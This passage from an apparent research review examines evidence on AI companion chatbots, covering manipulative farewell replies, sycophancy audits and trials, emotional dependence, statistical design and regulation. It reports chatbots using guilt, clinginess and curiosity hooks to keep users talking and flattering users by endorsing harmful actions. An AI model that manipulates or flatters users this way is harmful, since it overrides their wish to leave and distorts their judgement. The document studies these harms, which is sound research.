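People may have stayed longer because they were enjoying themselves. To check, De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt when they read the reply, with three questions each about enjoyment, curiosity, guilt and anger. They then used mediation analysis, as in the Replika trial, to see which feelings could explain the extra engagement.

Anger was linked to more messages and words after every tactic, but not to more time in the chat, which fits a short retort better than a renewed conversation. After Jessie "grabbed" one person by the arm, the person replied, "Are you threatening me?" Curiosity was linked to longer stays after the hint that the user might miss something. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effects.

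A second experiment, with 1,160 people, gives better evidence about enjoyment because it does not rely on mediation analysis. The hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral reply, while enjoyment differed by less than 2 points. Given the margin of error, a rise in enjoyment of more than about 6 points is unlikely. But participants rated whether continuing had seemed likely to be fun, so the experiment does not show whether they enjoyed the extra minutes once they had stayed.

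Curiosity explains less of the extra time than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. In the second experiment, the mediation analysis attributed only 6 to 7 extra seconds to curiosity. The same message had added 82 seconds in the first experiment, and the test statistics imply a similarly strong effect in the second, so measured curiosity accounts for roughly a tenth of the effect.

Politeness may explain much of the rest, since most people who are told there is one more thing to say ask what it is. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply, and classed 43% as polite, 31% as curious and 15% as negative. In 75% of the 250 conversations, the person repeated that they were leaving. The questionnaire had no questions about politeness, so the mediation analysis could not compare it with the other motives.

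The hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so it can work without much of a relationship. Guilt might work better on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year, but neither experiment could test this.

### Whether the tactics drive people away

A tactic that keeps people in a conversation could also make them quit the app. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges, imagined that it came from an app they used, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply and 43 after the chatbot hinted that the user would miss something. It was 70 after the chatbot implied that the user's leaving would hurt it, and 74 after it described holding the user back.

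The tactic that kept people longest therefore did the company no detectable harm, at least in people's predictions. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are poor at noticing this kind of manipulation. Still, they notice some of it, since readers rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply. De Freitas (2026) adds, in the abstract of a talk on the same research, that curiosity is less likely to make people stay when they perceive an intent to manipulate.

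Researchers would need to follow users after they leave to measure the actual effects of a companion's replies to goodbyes. A company could randomly vary those replies for a month and record which users return, subscribe or delete the app.

### How researchers measured flattery

Flattery may bring people back more reliably than a clingy goodbye. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it in 11 language models before testing what it does to people. They gave the models 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions. A language model then classified the replies:

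endorsement rate = affirming replies / (affirming replies + replies that explicitly do not affirm)

On the requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was "48% higher", apparently in percentage points, which would make it about 87%. The models endorsed 51% of the actions the forum had condemned and 47% of the harmful ones. The flattery was often subtle. An article from Stanford (2026) describes a user who had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model called this unconventional but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

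The endorsement rate leaves out replies that take no side. For the harmful actions, the median model took a side in only 1,432 of its 6,560 replies, so a rate of 47% means that it endorsed the action in about one reply in ten. For the Reddit posts, the human rate is zero because the team chose only posts that the forum had condemned, and a model that judged at random would endorse half of them. To show that a model favours the user rather than judging badly, researchers would also need its answers to posts where the forum had sided with the writer.

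The choice of human baseline led to an exchange in *Science*, the journal that published the study. Shaoshuai Meng's letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), questioned the method. In their reply, the researchers agreed that no single baseline is right, because people use a chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. Paid online raters had given results similar to Reddit's. Friends of the person asking might be more lenient or more frank, but the study does not show which.

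### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after the endorsing replies.

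| Outcome | Imagined conflicts (two experiments) | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 and +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −1.34 and −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 and +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return for similar advice | +0.83 and +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smaller for real quarrels, probably because people already had firm views about them, but all remained clear. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had met disapproval. This comparison was exploratory, but writing an apology is closer to behaviour than ticking a box. The researchers did not measure whether participants made up with the other person or came back to the chatbot.

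It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from flattery. The average willingness to put things right was about 4.4 after endorsement and 4.9 after disapproval. Flattery could have made people less willing than they would have been without advice, criticism could have made them more willing, or both. The experiments can't separate these effects because they had no neutral version, partly because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval.

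In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. The neutral chatbot offered several perspectives without taking sides. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

People still preferred asking friends and family for advice to asking AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with others. Both effects are small, at about 0.2 standard deviations.

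In another of the team's experiments, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one more often valued its objectivity. A company that follows users' immediate preferences will therefore tend to make its chatbot more flattering, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

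### Whether talking to AI leads people away from people

If one good conversation with AI makes someone more likely to choose AI next time, small shifts could add up. Researchers call this path dependence. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that it often starts by accident, for example when someone asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about a colleague. They expect the comfort to draw people back to AI and away from friends.

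Their article is an argument based on existing studies, and its main evidence comes from the 28-day ChatGPT trial described earlier. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose a human, and whether they would choose AI, to talk about personal issues. Among people assigned personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who chose their own topics, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Among those assigned non-personal topics, preferences hardly changed.

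Because topics were assigned at random, this is good evidence that personal conversations with ChatGPT shift stated preferences more than practical ones do. It does not support the idea that people's preferences shift by accident, because the participants who changed most had been told to discuss personal matters. Those who discussed practical subjects, the group most like the person with the tense email, barely changed.

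The shift in preference may not have affected behaviour, since the trial's revised abstract reports no significant effect on contact with family and friends.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), by the same team, reports a more direct test. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with AI or with another participant. The study then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their choice. After five minutes of texting, they said which they would choose next time. AI was chosen by 70.1% of those who had talked to AI and 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

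The team concludes that talking to AI made people more willing to choose it again. But readers can use the group sizes implied by the paper's statistical tests to work out how many people in each group had chosen AI at the start.

| Assigned partner | Chose AI before | Would choose AI next time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 points |
| Another participant | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 points |

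Most of the gap arose because people who talked to a stranger became keener on talking to people. They had expected to feel judged, but the stranger was much less judgmental than they feared. The two questions differed slightly because the second was about a future experience, which may have shifted the answers in both groups. A third group that talked to nobody would show how much each kind of conversation changed people's choices. Without that group, the experiment supports path dependence in both directions but gives little reason to think that talking to AI changes people's choices more than talking to a person does.

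The human option was also a stranger, so participants who chose AI in this experiment were not choosing it over a friend. The researchers acknowledge that people chose immediately after the conversation, while it was still fresh, and that some who were not given their preferred partner may have answered strategically.

### Why a claim of manipulation needs both an audit and a trial

An audit measures how often a chatbot does something in a given situation, while a trial measures how that behaviour affects people. Either can mislead on its own. In the experiment with assigned partners, people rated the AI as more empathetic when they had chosen it, although a language model scored its replies as equally empathetic either way. An audit of the text would not have shown this difference.

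The farewell study shows how the two fit together. The audit's most common tactic, suggesting that the user is leaving too soon, was one of the weakest in the experiment, while the strongest appeared in only about 6% of replies. Multiplying each tactic's share by the extra time it produced gives the average effect of a goodbye on the five apps:

0.058 × 82 + 0.050 × 47 + 0.074 × 39 + 0.128 × 27 + 0.079 × 26 = about 16 seconds

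This is a rough estimate, because real users may react differently from paid strangers and some replies count twice. It also applies only to people who say goodbye, which nearly a quarter of users did in the team's preliminary study of three apps. The immediate effect on how long users stay is therefore small. Any serious harm would have to come from repetition or fall on a minority who find it very hard to leave.

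To call a common behaviour manipulation, researchers need evidence that it changes what people do by exploiting a weakness or overriding what they want, since a good joke might also keep them talking. The flat enjoyment scores and the repeated goodbyes are evidence of this kind, but they do not show that any company intended the result. A model might have learned clingy farewells from human writing, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the cause was training, developers' instructions or something else.

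Audits also help readers judge whether a trial used a realistic chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot in the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), by contrast, the chatbots instructed to be more sycophantic scored higher on agreement and flattery than any other model the researchers measured. Such chatbots may have larger effects than the products people use.

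### Benchmarks and simulated users

Auditing by hand is slow, so researchers have built automatic tests. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) wrote 368 prompts covering 31 companionship behaviours and graded whether models' replies reinforced companionship, kept boundaries or did neither. Reinforcing replies were much more common in all four models they tested. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies INTIMA's measures to conversations in which simulated people confide in a chatbot, and uses three language models as judges. All three judges disagreed with one another in only about 1.6% of cases, but models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

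Some tests have been checked against people's perceptions. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tested for 14 human-like behaviours and found, with 1,101 participants, that its measurements predicted how human-like people considered the chatbot. Most of the behaviours appeared only after several turns, so single-prompt tests would miss them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) uses human ratings instead, which differed between deliberately sycophantic and restrained chatbots by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large difference.

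Neither check shows that a high score predicts dependence. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment peaked with a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot and was lower with the most effusive one, which gives reason to doubt that it does. A benchmark that only counts affectionate behaviour would rank those two in the wrong order. To validate such a test, researchers could randomly assign people to chatbots with different scores, then see whether the scores predict who stays, who returns and who stops calling friends. Simulated users need a similar check, because one that never gets bored, annoyed or attached cannot show how a real person would respond after several weeks.

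## Sample size, duration and the people trials leave out

Most of the trials described so far could detect a moderate change in the average participant, but were much less able to detect a small one or severe harm to a few people. They lasted only weeks, and most participants were adults without an established AI companion.

### Small average effects

The number of people a trial needs depends on its power, which is the probability of detecting an effect that really exists. For two equal arms:

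people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The number of people a trial needs per arm is about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², where d is the standardised effect, 1.96 is the value for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 is the value for 80% power. Detecting an effect of 0.10 therefore takes 2 × 7.84 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people per arm. Detecting an effect half that size takes four times as many.

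Adjusting for baseline scores multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between first and final scores. If r is 0.8, the trial needs about 565 people per arm. Loneliness is probably stable enough for this adjustment to help, since Fang and colleagues found in the 28-day ChatGPT trial that each extra point of loneliness at the start predicted 0.88 extra points at the end. The adjustment helps much less with emotional dependence, because people have no meaningful baseline score for a chatbot they have never used.

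Another way to reduce the number of participants needed is to have each person try both conditions. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people rated their dependence on generative AI after a period of friendly chats and after a period of journaling. Their ratings averaged 2.66 after chatting and 2.61 after journaling, and the confidence interval rules out an increase of more than about 0.2 standard deviations. That is precise for such a small study, but it does not rule out an effect of 0.10. A bond formed while chatting may also persist into the journaling period, which would hide part of the effect.

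### Rare harms

OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment, which is not necessarily harmful, in 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users. If a harm were equally common, the 981 people who finished the ChatGPT trial would include about 1.5 cases on average (981 × 0.0015 ≈ 1.5), and there would be a 23% chance of seeing none.

If a study of n people finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For a study of 981 people, the limit is 0.3%, or 30,000 people on a service with ten million users.

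The same rule applies to a reassuring result from Kirk and colleagues. Their participants could press a "Report Harm" button during any conversation, and used it only for technical problems. With 1,996 people in the month-long trial, that result is still compatible with a harm rate of 0.15%, even if everyone harmed would have pressed the button.

Comparing the rates in two arms takes far more people:

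people per arm = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

A two-arm trial would need about 15,600 people per arm to detect a doubling from 0.15% to 0.30%. Paying everyone who finished $100, the rate in the ChatGPT trial, would cost $3.1 million. If only 39% finished, as in that trial, researchers would have to enrol about 81,000 people.

A trial could be much smaller if it recruited people at higher risk. Detecting a doubling in the rate from 3% to 6% takes about 745 people per arm. However, researchers are most reluctant to expose these people to a suspected harm.

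### When participants leave

Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the ChatGPT trial finished it. Random assignment made the groups comparable at the start, but the people who remained in each group may not have been.

Some of the losses came from the researchers' own rules. Fang and colleagues excluded people who missed the daily task three days in a row, averaged fewer than ten messages a session, or did not complete a survey within 72 hours of receiving it. Someone whose mood collapsed in the third week could easily break one of these rules and be dropped from the results. Another rule excluded people who did not keep to their assigned mode. Only voice users could break this rule, because they could still type, while text users had no access to voice.

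Researchers can estimate how much uneven dropout might bias a result with Lee's bounds, a method published in 2009. Suppose ten people are assigned a warm chatbot and ten a neutral one. All ten in the warm group finish, with dependence scores of 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4, which average 2.6. Only eight in the neutral group finish, and their scores average 2.0, so the simple difference between the groups is 0.6.

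The method assumes that everyone who would finish with the neutral chatbot would also finish with the warm one. Two of the ten warm users are then people who would have left if given the neutral version. Nobody knows which two, so the researcher tries both extremes:

without the two highest scores: 2.25 − 2.0 = 0.25

without the two lowest scores: 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0

The effect lies between 0.25 and 1.0, before allowing for sampling error. It applies only to people who would finish the trial whichever arm they were assigned to. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) calls these people "always-responders".

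*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, estimated an effect of −4.96 on one task. The bounds accounting for dropout were −7.01 and −3.34, so dropout alone could not explain the result. On a second task the estimate was +0.77, but the bounds ran from −1.58 to +1.90, so even the direction of the effect was uncertain.

Uneven dropout does more damage when overall retention is low. Suppose 42% of people finish in one arm and 36% in the other. To bound the effect, the researcher must trim the highest or lowest 14% (6/42) of scores in the arm with more finishers. If scores are normally distributed, each bound is then about 0.26 standard deviations from the estimate. With the same six-point difference but rates of 94% and 88%, the distance is 0.13. Either distance could obscure an effect of 0.10, and recruiting more people would not bring the bounds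 closer together.

Kirk and colleagues largely avoided this problem, keeping about 90% of their participants, with similar dropout in every arm. Allowing one missed session a week and paying bonuses for completed weeks probably helped.

Equal dropout doesn't fully protect a trial from bias, though. A warm chatbot might keep lonely people in a trial and drive away those who find it creepy, while a neutral one does the reverse. The same number of people could leave each arm, but the people who stayed would differ, and the assumption behind Lee's bounds would be false. Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, notes that this assumption is sometimes doubtful and that even when it holds, the bounds are often too wide to be informative.

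### Four weeks against several years

People use chatbots for much longer than most trials last. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) reports that 47% of American teenagers have used them for at least a year. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,182 adult Character.AI users, half of whom had already used the platform for more than a year when they joined the study.

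Extending a four-week trend cannot replace a longer study. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points a week. At that rate it would rise by about 100 points in a year, which is the scale's full range. The increase must therefore slow, but the trial cannot show when, or whether distress later falls.

Longer studies lose more participants. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that only 979 of the 2,149 people in Folk and Dunn's year-long study completed all four surveys. Zhang and colleagues surveyed their participants again after about 12 months and reached 439, or 37%. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return.

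Most of that loss occurred because the team could not contact the roughly 60% of original participants who were no longer active on the recruitment platform. Of the roughly 480 who remained, more than 90% answered. Collecting separate contact details, with consent, would probably have kept more people in the sample than paying them more.

Among those who returned for the second survey, people more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being. The team first measured in-person contact in that survey, alongside current chatbot use and well-being, so chatbots may have displaced human company, but isolation may equally have led people to chatbots.

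Products also change during a long study. Zhang and colleagues could not tell when Character.AI updated its models or moderation between September 2024 and May 2026. Even after a short trial, a company may retire the model that was tested. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT about 11 months after the first results appeared.

Findings stay useful longer if they concern a measurable feature rather than a particular product. Kirk and colleagues can place a new model on their scale of relationship-seeking and predict how attached people will become to it. The prediction could still fail if the new model differs in other ways that matter, such as memory or voice.

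### Who is missing

The two largest month-long trials, by Fang and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues, admitted only adults. Yet NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbot use is already common among children. *I am here for you* (2025) finds that chatbots with a relational style appeal especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents, so results from adults may understate the effect on the young people most drawn to them.

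In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) call research that follows adolescents over time "especially limited". They describe one study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This is some evidence that distress comes first, though it does not rule out serious harm to a few teenagers.

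Researchers usually need a parent's permission to enrol a minor. That protects children, but it tends to exclude teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their parents, and hidden use may be the most worrying.

Trials also leave out people in crisis. Researchers may screen them out for safety, and those who are eligible may be unable to manage a daily task for a month. People in crisis may also be among the heaviest users. Nagata and colleagues cite a survey of 1,003 young adults in which those at elevated risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using generative AI intensively.

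Committed companion users have little reason to join a trial that replaces their companion with an unfamiliar chatbot. In the ChatGPT trial, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot, and those who had used one ended with higher dependence scores. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) did recruit such users, surveying 303 and following 110, but the 110 used a new chatbot, so the study did not follow their existing relationships directly.

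### Assigning people to a suspected harm

Ethics committees generally accept random assignment when experts disagree about which group will fare better, a condition called equipoise. Short trials of companions plausibly meet this condition, since previous results are mixed and participants talk to the chatbot for only minutes a day. Supporters can also argue that companies already provide such products to millions of people, and that without trials nobody will learn which designs are harmful.

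This argument weakens as evidence of harm accumulates, and it depends on how severe and reversible the suspected harm is. An adult can reasonably agree to risk some sadness when a study ends. But it would be indefensible to assign an affectionate chatbot to someone prone to delusions to see whether it triggers a psychotic episode, however useful the answer. Researchers can't justify that risk by pointing out that a company already exposes people to it.

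The trials used several safeguards. Fang and colleagues monitored daily use for extreme levels, found none, and provided mental health resources with every survey. Besides the harm button, Kirk and colleagues provided weekly educational material and a long debriefing about relationships with AI. At the end, 93.2% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study.

Safeguards such as weekly briefings from researchers make a trial less like ordinary use, because commercial companions do not normally include them. A trial that finds little harm under these conditions may therefore underestimate the risk elsewhere. The safeguards are still worth having, but reports of such trials should state this limitation.

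Researchers can also protect participants by setting in advance a level of distress at which a person stops using the chatbot but continues to answer surveys and be paid. This would improve the data too, because if people who are harmed leave the study altogether, the final results will make the chatbot look safer than it was.

### Studying harm without assigning it

Case reports are the main evidence on the most severe harms, including psychosis, but nobody knows how many similar people used a chatbot without becoming ill. The number of cases can also be misleading. For example, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* labels its sources as numbered cases, even though they include a survey of 1,004 students and a theoretical article.

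A case-control study starts with people who have suffered the harm and compares their earlier chatbot use with that of similar people who have not. Suppose 10% of the comparison group had used a companion heavily. If heavy use doubled the odds of a first psychotic episode, about 18% of the patients would have done so. Detecting that difference requires about 280 people in each group, compared with more than 31,000 people in the trial of a rare harm described above.

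This saving requires giving up randomisation. Patients and their families may search their memories harder for a cause than people in the comparison group do, which would exaggerate the link between chatbot use and illness. Early symptoms may also lead someone to talk to a chatbot all night before anyone recognises the illness. Usage logs from well before the first symptoms would reduce both problems, although loneliness or drug use could still confound the comparison.

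A registry would collect cases as they occur. Doctors could record the date of the first symptoms, the product and model version, and, with permission, the conversations. Researchers might then notice a cluster of cases within weeks of an update. To calculate a rate, they would also need user numbers from the company, since 30 cases among one million users are more alarming than 30 among ten million. Publicity can cause a surge in reports even when the risk hasn't changed, so researchers should follow up a cluster with a case-control study before blaming the update.

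Trials can also test a protective feature instead of exposure to a chatbot. As in the encouragement designs described earlier, everyone keeps the chatbot they already use, and a random half also get a feature such as a prompt to contact a friend. This is easier to justify with vulnerable users, and perhaps with teenagers. If the feature seems too promising to withhold, the company can eventually give it to everyone, in random order.

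Such a trial estimates the effect of the feature, which may be quite different from the effect of the chatbot itself. The feature could also backfire, for example if a person in distress takes a suggestion to call someone as a rejection. To detect a halving of a harm from 0.30% to 0.15%, the trial would still need about 15,600 people per arm, so in practice a large chatbot company would have to run it or give researchers access to its users.

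## Which evidence could support a regulation or a company policy

Legislators and companies can choose a rule without first settling whether AI companions are harmful in general. They need to know the effect of the specific feature in question, such as a break reminder that a legislator might require or a clingy farewell that a company might remove. Because each decision depends on a different effect, a study that is strong evidence for one can be nearly useless for another.

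### Matching decisions to study designs

| Decision | Estimand | Least evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Warn users about dependence | Use and distress among people who see the warning, against people who do not | Evidence that the warning is true, plus a randomised test of its wording |
| Require break reminders | Total use and distress with reminders, against the same chatbot without them | A company A/B test that surveys everyone assigned, several weeks later |
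| Limit relationship-seeking | Attachment and well-being with the behaviour the rule would ban, against what would replace it | A design trial lasting several weeks |
| Set a minimum age | Outcomes for minors who lose access, including those who switch to another chatbot, against minors who keep it | A comparison of people just below and just above an enforced age limit |
| Ban manipulative farewells | What people do after a manipulative reply, against an ordinary friendly one | An audit of real products and a single-session experiment |
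| Allow a seller's health claim | The advertised benefit, against what buyers would otherwise do | A randomised trial of that product, lasting as long as the claim implies |

A modest warning needs less evidence than a bold one. Surveys and forum posts are enough to support a warning that some users feel distressed when they lose access. The claim that heavy use makes people lonelier is causal, and no trial described here has established it.

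Break reminders that appear after three hours, as some laws require, would reach very few people. In the ChatGPT trial, participants averaged about five minutes a day. If one user in a hundred ever reaches three hours, and the reminder improves that person's well-being by 0.3 standard deviations, the average improvement across all users is 0.003 standard deviations, which no trial would detect. A company can avoid this problem by running a trial that compares only the people in each arm who reach three hours for the first time. The comparison is fair because both arms have had the same product until that moment.

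Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial has the right design to inform limits on relationship-seeking, but it changed many behaviours together. A legislator who wants to ban particular behaviours needs to know which of them matter. Researchers could test three features, such as claims of emotion, flattery and invitations to return, by switching each on or off independently. This would require eight versions of the AI, but half of all participants would have each feature, so the whole sample would help estimate each feature's average effect.

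No trial has tested an age limit. If a company enforces one strictly, researchers can use a regression discontinuity, which compares people just below and just above a cut-off. Suppose loneliness averages 44 on a 100-point scale among users a few weeks under 18 and 45 among those a few weeks over. If nothing else that affects loneliness changes at 18, gaining full access raised it by 1 point. The result would apply to 18-year-olds and might be quite wrong for 13-year-olds.

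The evidence on farewells already meets the minimum in the table, although the experiment did not include a friendly, open-ended reply for comparison. This evidence could support a ban meant to respect people's decision to leave. A ban meant to protect mental health would need evidence of harm over months, since the immediate effect was at most a minute or two of extra conversation.

### What American courts require of a restriction

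In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The majority held that games are protected speech and applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The state had to identify an actual problem and show that restricting speech was necessary to solve it. The Court objected that nearly all the research was "based on correlation, not evidence of causation".

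Better study designs would not have answered all of the Court's objections. Some of the studies were experiments, in which children behaved slightly more aggressively for a few minutes after playing, for example by making louder noises. The Court considered these effects tiny and no larger than those of cartoons, which California had not restricted. It also refused to let the legislature rely on its own prediction when studies conflicted. Justice Breyer, who dissented, thought that the studies were good enough and that judges should defer to elected legislators on such questions.

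A survey linking AI companions to loneliness would fail this standard because it doesn't show causation. Kirk and colleagues' trial would meet that requirement, but it found only a modest rise in separation distress and no detectable difference in emotional health between the warmer and colder versions. Its participants were also adults, so a court might doubt that it justifies a law about children.

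It is unclear whether courts will apply the *Brown* test to chatbots. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, argues that a chatbot's output may not be anyone's protected speech, because no human chose the words. It cites a 2024 opinion in which Justice Barrett suggested that protection may weaken as a system acts more independently of people. In a Florida case about a 14-year-old's suicide, a judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence and let the lawsuit proceed, but the parties settled before a higher court could rule.

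Rules that do not depend on what the chatbot says are more likely to survive a court challenge, even if its output is protected speech. Courts usually apply a more lenient test, intermediate scrutiny, to such rules, and a time limit or a ban on push notifications would probably qualify. A ban on expressing romantic interest is harder to defend because it targets content. Courts assess compulsory warnings separately and more readily accept them when they are factual and uncontroversial, which is another reason to prefer the modest warning.

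Lawsuits by individuals require yet another kind of evidence. A plaintiff generally has to show that the product more likely than not caused the harm, while a trial estimates only averages. Some American courts connect the two through relative risk:

share of exposed cases due to the exposure = (risk with exposure − risk without) / risk with exposure

Among exposed users who become dependent, the share whose dependence is due to the exposure exceeds one half only if exposure more than doubles the risk. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, about 25.2% of people given relationship-seeking versions of the AI showed the dependency profile, compared with 20.8% of those given relationship-avoiding versions. The share is therefore (25.2 − 20.8) / 25.2, or about 17%. These figures alone would not show that the warmer design caused a particular user's dependence, but chat records and medical history might.

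### Health claims and precautionary rules

Under US consumer protection law, a company needs a reasonable basis for an advertising claim before making it. For health claims, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects "competent and reliable scientific evidence". In its 2022 guidance, the FTC says this generally means randomised trials in people. The government does not have to show that the product harmed anyone, only that the claim was misleading or lacked support.

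The 15-minute experiments could support a claim such as "people felt less lonely after a chat" if the advertised product resembles the one tested. They could not support "overcomes loneliness", which implies a lasting change. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in its November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. Two companies advertise an FDA designation that speeds up review, which buyers could easily mistake for approval.

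The FTC can also act against unfair practices. It must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits do not outweigh it. This could cover manipulative messages that a companion sends when a user says goodbye, but an extra minute of conversation is unlikely to count as substantial injury.

Precautionary rules let governments act before anyone has proved harm. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour, if this causes or is "reasonably likely to cause" significant harm. The company need not have intended the distortion. A separate clause bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social circumstances.

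Even so, the EU test is hard to meet. A regulator must show that the technique impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision, that the person decided differently as a result, and that this caused significant harm or was likely to. An audit and a short experiment could help show that the technique was used and that it changed people's decisions, but the farewell studies provide little evidence about significant harm.

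### What current rules require companies to measure

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What companies must measure or report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | From July 2027, the yearly number of crisis referrals, and their safety protocols |
| California's SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Signed in September 2026, with most duties starting in July 2027 | Risks to children before release, whether families can use the safety settings, and later independent audits |
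| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | No outcomes, although companies must try to detect suicidal thoughts |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force since July 2026 | Safety assessments before launch and when a service reaches a certain size |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | In force since February 2025 | No routine measurement |
| FTC inquiry into companion chatbots | Opened in September 2025 | One-off answers about how companies test for and monitor harm |

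None of these rules requires a company to measure emotional dependence or loneliness in a representative sample of its users.

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but their annual reports need only include descriptions of their protocols and the number of times they referred users to crisis services. Suppose one company makes 10,000 referrals among 1 million users and another makes 20,000 among 10 million. The second looks worse, although its referral rate is a fifth of the first's. A company that improves its detection will also report more referrals, even if its users are no more distressed. An earlier draft of the bill, summarised in a California Legislature analysis, would also have required regular independent audits and counts of detected suicidal ideation.

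Adam's Law, named after a Californian teenager, Adam Raine, who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, is much more detailed. By default, the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turns off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest, claiming emotions, flattering excessively, discouraging breaks or encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support.

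The lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that the law keeps SB 243's broad definition of a companion chatbot, so it probably covers some general assistants. They also note that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the children's protections. Going by the statute's wording, SB 243's requirement to remind minors every three hours to take a break ends in January 2027, six months before the new limits begin.

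Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, operators must assess risks to children and cite the public benchmarks and research they consulted. If they relied only on public benchmarks, they must explain why. They do not have to test whether the chatbot makes children dependent. The only study of people the law explicitly requires, starting by January 2028, is a test of whether children and parents can find and use the safety settings.

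An earlier version of California's SB 1119 could have made more evidence public. It would have given qualified researchers access to anonymised, aggregated audit data and required the attorney general to publish annual findings, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' May 2026 analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The final law contains neither provision. Large operators must have a first audit by 2029 and publish a high-level summary, but the full reports stay confidential even when the attorney general obtains them.

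New York's law requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and to remind all users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. The Assembly committee reported in July 2026 that New York had recently passed a stricter bill on children's chatbots, S. 9051. Some groups asked California to copy parts of it and explicitly ban simulated intimacy, affection and friendship with children.

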